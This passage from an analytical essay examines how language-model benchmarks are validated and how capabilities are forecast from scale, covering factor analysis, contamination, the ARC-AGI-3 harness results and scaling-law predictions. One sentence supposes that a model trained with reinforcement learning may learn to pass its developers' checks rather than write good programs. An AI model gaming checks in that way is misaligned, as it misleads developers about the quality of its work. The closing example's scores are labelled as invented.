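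Their other example is theory of mind, the capacity to work out what others believe and want. Psychologists expect theory-of-mind tests to correlate in great apes, including humans, because apes have had to cooperate and compete with their own kind, and the tests do correlate. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see no similar reason to expect this in language models, and conclude that the same tests are uncorrelated and invalid when models take them.

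This conclusion is premature. Researchers can check whether two tests correlate across models by giving both to a few dozen models. The lack of an evolutionary story may make a correlation harder to interpret, but it doesn't rule one out, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report no measurements for theory of mind. They consider the reply that a model must simulate people's minds to predict what people write, and answer that this makes the tests only as trustworthy as the compression hypothesis. Given the mixed results from Othello and Manhattan, that is a fair reason for caution.

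### Whether a model needs a niche

Requiring an evolutionary niche seems too strict even for people. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so humans did not evolve to read, yet psychologists have good tests of reading. Those tests work because teachers and employers broadly agree on what successful reading is. If a culture can give a human ability its purpose, engineers and users can presumably do the same for a machine. We can test whether a calculator can add, for example, even though it has no evolutionary history.

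The training objective could also determine what a model is for. On one popular view in the philosophy of biology, hearts are for pumping blood because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. A model's parameters likewise have their present values because earlier adjustments lowered the loss. A model trained only on text would then be for predicting text, and one later trained with reinforcement learning would also be for solving the tasks its developers rewarded.

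Low loss on text is a definite but narrow success condition. It gives no reason to divide a model's abilities into arithmetic, theory of mind and so on. Reinforcement learning gives some reason to do so, since a laboratory that rewards working programs has specified what programming is for. Even then, the model may learn to pass the laboratory's checks rather than to write good programs.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves come close to a simpler answer when they write that cognitive ability is ultimately "reflected in reliable success in action". A hospital that wants to know whether a model can read X-rays needs a large and varied sample of X-rays, but it doesn't need a theory of the model's niche. The hospital also knows what counts as success in this case, so their objection that we don't know the success condition for a model's behaviour doesn't apply.

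The objection is stronger for broad abilities such as reasoning. People care about success on a logic puzzle mainly as evidence of how the model will do on other tasks. A tester can therefore do without an evolutionary niche, but still needs evidence that success on one task correlates with success on others. Psychologists have been working out how to collect such evidence for about seventy years.

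### How psychologists validate a test

Psychologists use the word "construct" for something they can't observe directly, such as anxiety or verbal ability. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct its designers say it does. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies two of psychology's criteria to language models. Tests of the same construct should agree with one another (convergent validity), and agree more closely than tests of different constructs do (discriminant validity).

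MATH and FrontierMath are both benchmarks of mathematics problems. If both measure mathematical ability, a model that scores above average on one should score above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a history quiz, the correlations are evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, not of mathematical ability in particular.

Factor analysis puts this into an equation:

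*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of one model's test scores and *f* is a shorter list of its unobserved abilities, called factors. The table *L* contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each factor influences each test, and *e* is the part of each score that the factors don't explain, such as the effect of one benchmark's confusing instructions. If the tests share a single factor and the scores are standardised, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations.

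An exploratory factor analysis can return any pattern of loadings. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand which tests depend on which factor, so the data can contradict the proposal. The comparative fit index, a common measure of how well the proposal fits the data, runs from 0 to 1, and social scientists usually want at least 0.90.

Two other checks can add to the evidence from correlations. Scores on an arithmetic test should stay about the same when "Sophie has five apples" becomes "Omar has five pears". A measured ability should also predict performance on tasks that weren't used to measure it. Prediction is the most demanding of these checks, as it was for loss curves.

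### One factor behind most benchmarks

Burnell, Hao and colleagues were the first to apply factor analysis to language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). According to Kearns, they analysed the scores of 29 models, with 410 million to 530 billion parameters, on 34 tasks from HELM, a collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension explained the most shared variance, 33%, and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

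The study had more tasks than models, so this factor structure is uncertain. The fit index was only 0.70, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample. The factor names also depend on judgment. The "reasoning" factor included mathematics problems, but also BBQ, a set of questions designed to detect social bias.

Ilić and Gignac used far more data in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates and kept 591, with scores on 12 tests. They tried grouping the tests by a standard theory of human abilities, which separates fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and other abilities. Neither that grouping nor a single factor fit the data well. They got an acceptable fit with a general factor behind all 12 tests plus a weaker factor for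 knowledge and literacy.

The general factor was very strong, explaining 65.6% of the variance with an average loading of 0.81. But Ilić and Gignac arrived at this structure after other structures had failed on the same data, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The failure of the human scheme is arguably more useful, because that scheme was definite enough for the data to reject it.

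Later studies found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and one factor explained 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the main component explained 90%, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks. The same paper reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. MMLU-Pro was not one of the five benchmarks, and including it might well have lowered the 90% figure.

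These studies suggest that tests for machines correlate too much, not too little as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin worried. Researchers can easily find convergent validity, but it is hard to find discriminant validity, which would show that a mathematics benchmark measures mathematics in particular.

### How much of the general factor is size

Kearns suspects that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Engineers choose a model's parameter count, unlike the size of a person's brain, and this count affects nearly every score. A program that finds what varies most across a set of models could therefore recover the parameter count even if its data didn't include it.

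Kearns tested this on Hugging Face's OpenLLM Leaderboard. After he dropped models with missing results, 4,395 remained, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores came from 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. In one task, Snarks, the model must detect sarcasm, and in another it must identify the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. Unlike Ilić and Gignac, Kearns did not remove near-duplicate models, so his sample contains less independent information than its size suggests.

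The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks about recalling the properties of listed objects had a correlation of 0.93, while sports knowledge and a puzzle about liars had a correlation of 0.11. Size alone explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task.

An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, and log size explained 47% of its variation. Kearns then built what he calls the structured capabilities model, which differs from the ordinary one in two ways. It lets size influence the abilities directly, so that each ability equals a constant times the logarithm of the parameter count, plus an error. It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve:

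score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*α*(*θ* − *β*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *β* is the task's difficulty, *α* sets how steeply the score rises around that difficulty and *c* is the score from guessing. On a task with four options, a model whose ability just matches the difficulty gets 0.25 + 0.75/2, or 62.5%.

| Analysis | Shared variance explained by the largest factors | Variation in each factor explained by log size |
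|---|---|---|
| Straight line, size left out | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% |
| S-shaped curve, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% |
| S-shaped curve, size included | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% |

Kearns concludes that including size exposes the dominant factor as an illusion, but his own results don't support that explanation. The dominant factor had already split up in the second analysis, which used the S-shaped curve but left size out, and adding size then changed almost nothing. The curve therefore seems to have caused the split. Size also explains less than half of the dominant factor's variation, so "proxy for size" overstates the relationship. Training compute might explain more. Parameter count is a poor measure of it, because two models of the same size may have been trained on very different amounts of text.

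Kearns also tested how well his method predicts scores. For each of the 19 tasks, he estimated each AI model's abilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of the task's scores to learn how they depended on those abilities, and then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method and 1.47 for a rival method from "observational scaling laws", which estimates abilities without allowing for measurement error. His method had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if the two methods were equally good, it would do at least that well 18% of the time by chance. One task, about working out when someone could have been somewhere, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the averages. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant.

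Predicting from size alone gave an error of 3.56, far worse than either method. The other tasks therefore provide a lot of information about a model that its parameter count doesn't. This is the best evidence in the thesis that the factors represent more than size.

Kearns's reading of the three factors is plausible. The factor that improves at the smallest model sizes involves counting and simple parsing, the next involves sarcasm and common-sense causes, and the last, which appears mostly in the largest models, involves keeping track of changes over several steps. But he arrived at these descriptions after seeing the loadings, and he acknowledges that a confirmatory study should come next.

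### The circularity

A researcher might extract the general factor from a set of models' scores, call it cognitive ability, and find that it rises with model size. If the factor is a proxy for size, this finding is circular and doesn't show that larger models have more cognitive ability.

The same thing would happen if children aged 4 to 14 took tests of vocabulary, throwing and jigsaw puzzles. Their scores would all correlate, because older children do better on all three, and factor analysis would return a factor close to age. We would learn nothing new by finding that this factor increases with age, even if we called it intelligence. Psychologists avoid the problem by comparing children of the same age.

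The structured capabilities model uses an AI model's size to estimate its ability, so those estimates can't be evidence that ability grows with size. This circularity is easier to miss in an ordinary factor analysis, because parameter counts are not an input.

The circularity is only partial. Scores on most benchmarks could have stayed flat as models grew, and on some tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize they fell, so it is a real finding that larger models score higher on most benchmarks. But the graph can't establish that one cognitive ability produces the scores, because two tests that each correlate at 0.7 with the logarithm of model size, and have nothing else in common, will still correlate with each other at 0.49.

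When Kearns removed the effect of parameter count from each score, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation evidently has another source, which might be an ability or the amount and quality of training text, which he did not control for.

A researcher could avoid this circularity by building the measure from models that have the same size and training compute but differ in their data and design. If the measure predicted those models' results on new tasks, that would be some evidence that it measures an ability. The researcher could then apply the measure unchanged to larger models and see whether scores rise.

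### Leaked answers and familiar puzzles

A measure can pass all these statistical checks even when the scores are misleading. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, is a particular problem for the scaling hypothesis because it can produce the predicted result. Larger training runs usually take in more text, and larger models memorize more of it. Suppose two models can each solve 40% of the questions on a test without having seen the answers, and 30% of the questions have leaked. If the small model has memorized a tenth of the leaked answers and the large one nine-tenths, they will score about 42% and 56%, a 14-point difference despite equal ability.

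Rewording the questions can expose this kind of memorisation. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted models' scores. A model may do worse on reworded questions because of contamination or because it is sensitive to phrasing, but either way the original score overstated how well it could do arithmetic.

Another precaution is to keep the questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of abstract puzzles that people find easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports top scores only on its private and semi-private puzzles, to reduce overfitting and contamination.

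Keeping test puzzles secret can't stop a laboratory from training on similar ones, though. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from the previous record of 7.8%. The foundation attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the puzzle format had become public. It compares the result with Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 had a much smaller lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and only tied with two rivals. In a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

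Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though he can't tell from his benchmark what data Anthropic used. Comparing the two benchmarks is a small check on convergent validity. If both measure the ability to learn unfamiliar rules, a large gain on one should come with a comparable gain on the other.

### Performance and competence

Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, or knowledge of a language, from performance, which is what the speaker actually says, sometimes while tired or distracted. A test likewise records a model's performance under particular conditions, so a low score may reflect those conditions rather than a lack of ability, as when testers gave GPT-3 five-digit sums without commas.

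In a newer case, Huang, Liu and colleagues tested 49 models on short conversations in which another language model played a person in distress (*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, 2026). They scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including restraint in giving advice. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the restraint score fell by 2.44 points, but the average over nine qualities fell by only 0.32, which hid the change. GPT-5 showed less restraint by default but could still hold back. When the researchers added an instruction to listen rather than solve the problem, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points, above GPT-4.1's score without the instruction.

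Across all the models Huang and colleagues tested, restraint depended on a model's generation, not its scale. If the measure is sound, this would be a counterexample to the idea that every ability grows with compute. But language models did the scoring, and on real support conversations their scores correlated with participants' ratings at 0.40 at best. Huang and colleagues point out that people also agree poorly about such conversations (about 0.45), so there is no firm human standard. Restraint is therefore a less secure construct than mathematical ability, where people agree on the right answers.

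### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest recent example of how much conditions matter. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. A language model needs a harness to play, which is the software that passes it each new screen and carries out its moves.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for OpenAI's newest model: 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts long histories so earlier work remains usable. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons, affected scores very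 differently in the two setups.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the model still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. At medium effort, changing the harness raised the score by 60 points. All the scores in the table came from the same trained model, so training compute explains none of the differences between them.

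OpenAI had already complained about the Standard setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No leading model had got beyond the first level of one game with the official harness, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the new overall score at 38.3%, compared with the official 7.8%. That is nearly five times as high, but OpenAI's title claims a tripling, so OpenAI probably used a different baseline.

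François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, would allow general-purpose settings that any customer can use but forbid harnesses built for the benchmark. He accepts that companies may then use different settings, as long as they report the settings and the cost. This rule is sensible for a competition but too loose for testing the scaling hypothesis, because a newer model's gains from a better harness would look like gains from compute. TNW found that reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

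Both of Astra's scores can be disputed as measures of its ability. The Standard harness tests a mixture of skills, much as a maze would test both note-taking and maze-solving in someone who forgot everything except a page of notes. But a sceptic could regard compaction as outside help. Before the test, researchers have to decide whether they are measuring an ability of the trained network alone or of the network together with its memory.

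The higher score also doesn't settle whether the test has ecological validity. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's view that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, because closed puzzles with fixed rules lack the complexity of the real world. OpenAI's definition of general intelligence refers to economically valuable work. An article in EconoTimes (2026), published on 28 October with the two scores unchanged, points out that OpenAI had released no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks.

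### Scales that outlast a benchmark

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once they all score near 100%, so researchers have tried to build scales that can still compare models as they improve. For example, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues first grade the questions, using 18 rubrics that each describe how much of one ability or kind of knowledge a question demands. *Scales++* (2025) borrows this method and has GPT-4o grade every question from 0 to 5 on 16 such dimensions, including logical reasoning and social cognition.

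A model's level is roughly the demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. If it correctly answers 90% of the questions at level 2 in quantitative reasoning, half of those at level 3 and 10% at level 4, its level is about 3. This doesn't depend on which other models were tested. That largely avoids the circularity of the factor studies, because nothing in the construction of the scale forces larger models to higher levels. Zhou and colleagues also use the demands to predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, even one from an unfamiliar benchmark, so the scales can be checked against its answer to each question.

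The method assumes that a language model can rate the demands correctly, and that the same features make a question hard for people and for machines. The second assumption is sometimes false. Strong models have made mistakes on spelling puzzles that children find easy, because models process text as tokens instead of letters.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index instead reduces results from many benchmarks to one number per model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

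1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* sets how sharply scores rise. This is the curve that Kearns uses, without the allowance for guessing. Because benchmarks overlap in the models that have taken them, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test.

The index assumes one dimension is enough. The factor studies give this some support, but a single number would miss a change like GPT-5's loss of restraint. Training compute is not an input, so the index could in principle fail to rise as compute increases. It is harder to test whether the index rises in a straight line, because the spacing of the scale comes from the assumed curve. If someone stretched the upper end of the scale and adjusted the curve to match, every predicted benchmark score would stay the same, but steady growth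 would become accelerating growth. A forecast of a new model's score on a named benchmark avoids this problem because it is the same on either scale.

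## Forecasting an ability before the model is trained

The strong reading also lacks a forecast of a specific score at a specific scale. Several groups have tried to make such forecasts, but their best results are for abilities that small models already showed to some degree, whereas the strong reading is about abilities that small models seem to lack.

### Extrapolating the score

The simplest method extrapolates a score much as one would extrapolate a loss. A researcher tests several small models, converts their scores so that they lie on a roughly straight line against the logarithm of compute, extends the line and converts back. The conversion matters because a percentage can't pass 100. A common conversion replaces an accuracy *p* with its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the straight line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to accuracy. If a tenfold increase in compute raises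 accuracy from 10% to 20%, this method predicts 36% after the next tenfold increase.

Another conversion assumes that −log *p* falls as a power law in compute, and it predicts 32%. After two more tenfold increases, the earlier conversion predicts 74% and this one predicts 58%. Both curves fit the original scores of 10% and 20% exactly, so those scores are no reason to prefer either.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of this kind. It concerns HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which the model writes a short Python function and passes if the function works. OpenAI assumed that

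−average(log pass rate) = *α* · *C*^(−*k*)

where the average runs over a group of problems, *C* is training compute, and *α* and *k* are fitted constants. It fitted the law to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI says it registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began.

The GPT-4 Technical Report sorted the problems into six groups by how hard smaller models found them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one the report plotted. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the prediction on the easiest group, which is a useful sign that the method could fail.

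But the six groups leave out the 15 hardest problems. Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI fitted its law only to problems that every small model had solved at least once in many attempts. It therefore made no forecast for the problems most relevant to the strong reading. It also published the forecast together with the result, so outsiders can't check when the forecast was made.

OpenAI admitted that some abilities were still hard to predict, such as performance on the betting task, where GPT-4 reversed the earlier decline. It planned to register forecasts for various abilities before later large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

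The number of attempts allowed also changes the curve. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) studied the public Pythia models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The exponent for compute was about 0.15 with one attempt per problem and about 0.3 with 10,000. The study then used models trained with less compute to predict the pass rates of the one trained with the most, about 2.16 × 10²² operations. That model already existed, so this was a check made afterwards rather than a forecast. Anyone registering a forecast would need to fix the number of attempts along with the score.

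### From compute to loss to score

A researcher can also forecast a loss first and then convert it into a score. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) does this for CORE, a collection of 22 language tasks, in three steps:

1. For each of 17 selected tasks, fit a power law with a floor that relates compute to the model's loss on the correct answers.
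2. For each task, fit an S-shaped curve that relates this loss to accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero.
3. Average the 17 predicted accuracies and multiply by a fitted constant to estimate the score on the full collection.

The study excluded one model, trained with 1.225 × 10²¹ operations, from every fit. The method predicted a score of 0.3837 for it, and the model scored 0.3865 ± 0.0015. The difference is under 1% of the score, but nearly twice the stated uncertainty. This is among the best results of 2026. Instead of general pre-training loss, the method uses loss on the answers themselves, which is much closer to what the tasks measure.

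Pre-training loss can predict task performance well in a narrow field. *Predict before you train* (2026) trained models on particle physics data, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a specific task) to separate interesting collisions from background. Across 141 saved models, including five large ones left out of the original loss fit, lower pre-training loss was associated with better background rejection, averaged over five fine-tuning runs per model. The paper warns that loss alone may not predict performance on new physics questions.

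Some forecasts cover only the rest of a training run that has already begun. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used proxies for accuracy, substitute statistics that change more predictably. It fitted curves to early copies of OLMo-3-7B and extrapolated to about four times their compute. In the later stage that trains the model to reason, it extrapolated to nearly twice the compute, with a mean normalised error of 0.038. The best proxies in that stage had a rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy, so even a perfect forecast of the proxy would leave some doubt about accuracy.

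Lourie and colleagues found that 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much, showed no trend or suddenly broke upwards. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A sudden but regular S-shaped rise fails that test, although a different curve might have predicted it. The 39% therefore measures how often one family of curves succeeds, and Lourie and colleagues describe it as a finding about current practice.

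Their examples should worry a forecaster more than the percentage does. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but different curves when they measured it on computer code. On CoQA, a reading comprehension test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better. Any forecast based on loss therefore has to specify which text the loss is measured on.

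Even then, a trend can depend on details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to follow no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of loss.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

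Many of these benchmarks are multiple choice, which creates a separate difficulty. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a score is calculated, from the model's raw probabilities to its final accuracy. Across five model families and twelve benchmarks, it measures how closely each question's score tracked compute at each stage.

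The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer among everything it might write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. The marking program then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, after which only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Choosing the most probable option and marking it right or wrong lowered the share further.

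Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it also depends on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a 40% probability. If three wrong options get 20% each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets the remaining 60%, it answers wrongly. Forecasting the right answer's probability therefore isn't enough to predict whether the model will choose it.

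Scaling can turn a right answer into a wrong one even as the model gives the right answer more probability. For example, a small model might give the right answer 10% and the best wrong option 5%, with the rest on words that are not among the options. A larger model might give them 40% and 50%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that probability on right and wrong options tends to rise together, presumably because larger models learn what a plausible answer looks like.

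They argue that these changes don't cancel out over many questions, since a shift between two wrong options affects accuracy only if one of them is close in probability to the right answer. The Brier score, which the 2023 mirage paper used to remove apparent jumps, doesn't restore the lost predictability. A forecaster would need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question, and nobody knows yet whether that is possible. The close forecast for CORE suggests the problem may be manageable for an average over many tasks within one series of models. Written answers seem the safer choice for forecasting a single ability.

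### Observational scaling laws

Training a series of models is too expensive for most universities. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid the expense by using public models that other people have trained. They can't simply plot these models' scores against compute, because some families get far more ability from the same compute than others. Their method therefore puts a measure of general ability between compute and the target score:

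1. Collect the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks.
2. Reduce each model's eight scores to three numbers that keep about 97% of the variation. The first number, which is roughly a weighted average, accounts for nearly 80%.
3. Within each family, check that these numbers rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve from the three numbers to the score on the target task, using only weaker models.
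5. Put a stronger model's three numbers into the curve to predict its score.

In the NeurIPS version of Ruan and colleagues' paper, a tenfold increase in compute raises the first number by 0.52 in the Llama-2 family, 0.17 in Pythia and 0.13 in OPT. The Llama-2 line is fitted to only three models, so its perfect fit is unsurprising. Still, the differences between families are large enough to explain why compute alone predicts poorly across them.

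For their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² operations) and predicted the scores of 30 models above that limit. They illustrate the results with four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The scores followed smooth curves, and the predictions were far more accurate than those based on compute. But many of the 47 models were already close to perfect on the arithmetic tasks, so Ruan and colleagues made the test harder by cutting the limit to a quarter of its original value. The change was sensible, but they made it after seeing the scores.

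They also used the scores of much weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. Programming ability had a large weight in the prediction.

These were fits to models that already existed. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas and, unlike OpenAI, publicly promised to check them against later models. By September they had checked the formulas against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and they report that the predictions for the four tasks remained accurate.

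The method cannot by itself forecast an untrained model's abilities, because step 5 requires that model's benchmark scores. The published formulas predict how well a model with given scores will answer questions in Persian. To make this prediction before training, a laboratory would first have to estimate the scores by extending its own model family's line from step 3, which adds another error. The successful predictions therefore mainly show that supposedly emergent abilities improve together with ordinary ones, which is evidence against the idea that each new ability develops independently.

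Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, predict scores from compute alone, using thousands of public models. They estimate the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of compute, fit an S-shaped curve to these scores, and test the curve on models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

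An error of two points is less precise than it sounds. It can mean that 4% of models beat the curve instead of 2%, and a useless curve drawn at a perfect score would also be off by only two points. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a second measure, which penalises curves that are too high as well as too low. On that measure, their curve's error is about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignores compute. They tested the curve only at levels of compute that the earlier models had covered, so they were forecasting newer models rather than larger ones. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, newer models kept beating the curve at the same compute, so some of the recent progress in mathematics evidently comes from better data or training methods.

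### Fine-tuning small models

None of these methods helps much when every existing model scores at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case. Weak models fine-tuned on examples of a task began to beat chance at a higher loss than untuned models did. The more examples used in fine-tuning, the higher the loss at which improvement began.

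They describe the score as flat until the loss *L* falls to some point *E*, and rising in a straight line afterwards:

score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Here *B* is the score from guessing and *A* is how fast the score then rises. The point *E*, where the graph bends, depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

*E* = *k* · (log *D*)^*α* + *c*

with *k*, *α* and *c* fitted to the data. The researchers fine-tune saved copies of a small model on different numbers of examples and fit both equations together. They then set *D* to the handful of solved examples that a tester would put in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning, and a scaling law converts it into compute.

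Snell and colleagues fitted the equations to copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted bend was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss in natural logarithms) of the true one. They then left out the most capable copies to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, it predicted the bend from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past it. The figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded.

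A tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous. Snell and colleagues also forecast when models in the LLaMA 2 series would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems. They put that point 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model and estimate that reaching it would take about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold change in model size. A prediction could therefore count as successful with an error about as large as the lead it gives, though most of their errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats.

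The APPS forecast ranges from 250 to 500 billion parameters. Nobody can check it, because Meta released no larger model in that series. The other results are all reconstructions of bends that larger models had already passed. Snell and colleagues also don't know why fine-tuning moves the bend. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already has or help it learn a new one faster, and the two explanations could lead to different forecasts for tasks that combine many skills.

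### What the record does to the strong reading

| Prediction | Fixed in advance? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4's coding | Yes, but not publicly | Accurate from 1,000 times less compute, except on the easiest problems; hardest 15 left out |
| Ruan and colleagues: 20 later models | Formulas yes; inputs came from the finished models | Reported as accurate on four "emergent" tasks |
| Ruan and colleagues: 30 stronger models | No | Far better than predictions from compute |
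| Snell and colleagues: start of improvement on four benchmarks | No | Within 0.1 nats, from 1.9 to 4.3 times less compute |
| *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*: average of 22 tasks | No, but one model left out of the fits | Predicted 0.3837, observed 0.3865 |

When small models can already do a little of a task, forecasters can predict the performance of models trained with about a thousand times more compute. When small models seem unable to do the task at all, that falls to about four times more. Both figures come from very few cases, but the gap suggests that the unpredictability people noticed in 2022 depended partly on how weak an ability was in the models they could test.

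Each successful forecast supports the link between scale and ability and leaves the strong reading with one fewer example. A supporter can still claim that larger models gain new abilities, perhaps suddenly, but not that nobody could have predicted the ability that was forecast.

### A test that could fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin advise researchers to pre-register their predictions, vary the metrics, and explain why a model of a given scale should have the predicted ability.

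The example below follows this advice. It is constructed: nobody has run it, and all its scores are invented.

The ability is keeping track of a situation through a series of changes. Four tasks measure it: people swapping seats, cups changing places, money moving between accounts, and a robot turning and moving on a grid. Each problem has six changes, and the model writes down the situation after each one. A program generates 2,000 new problems per task after training, so the answers can't have been in the training data. The testers have already checked, on models of equal size and compute, that scores on the four tasks correlate more closely with one another than with scores on a vocabulary test.

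The two metrics are the strict score, which is the share of problems with all six steps right, and the step score, which is the share of individual steps that are right. A step counts as right if it follows from the model's own previous line. If growth is smooth, the strict score may seem to rise suddenly while the step score rises steadily. The registered explanation for growth is that larger models make fewer errors per step.

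*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) screened eleven benchmarks before comparing small models and dropped three. WinoGrande scores were still at chance at 10²⁰ operations, BoolQ scores fell as compute rose, and COPA had only 100 questions, which gave each score a standard error of 4.8 points. Dropping COPA would be right for this forecast too, but dropping every task on which small models score at chance would remove the abilities that might emerge. The testers therefore keep those tasks and plan more attempts.

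The laboratory trains models at seven levels of compute from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations, each about three times the last. With 20 tokens per parameter, they range from about 290 million to 9 billion parameters. There are five runs at each level with different random seeds. The average scores at every second level are:

| Training compute | Strict score | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.005% | 19% |
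| 10²⁰ | 0.25% | 37% |
| 10²¹ | 2.7% | 55% |
| 10²² | 12% | 70% |

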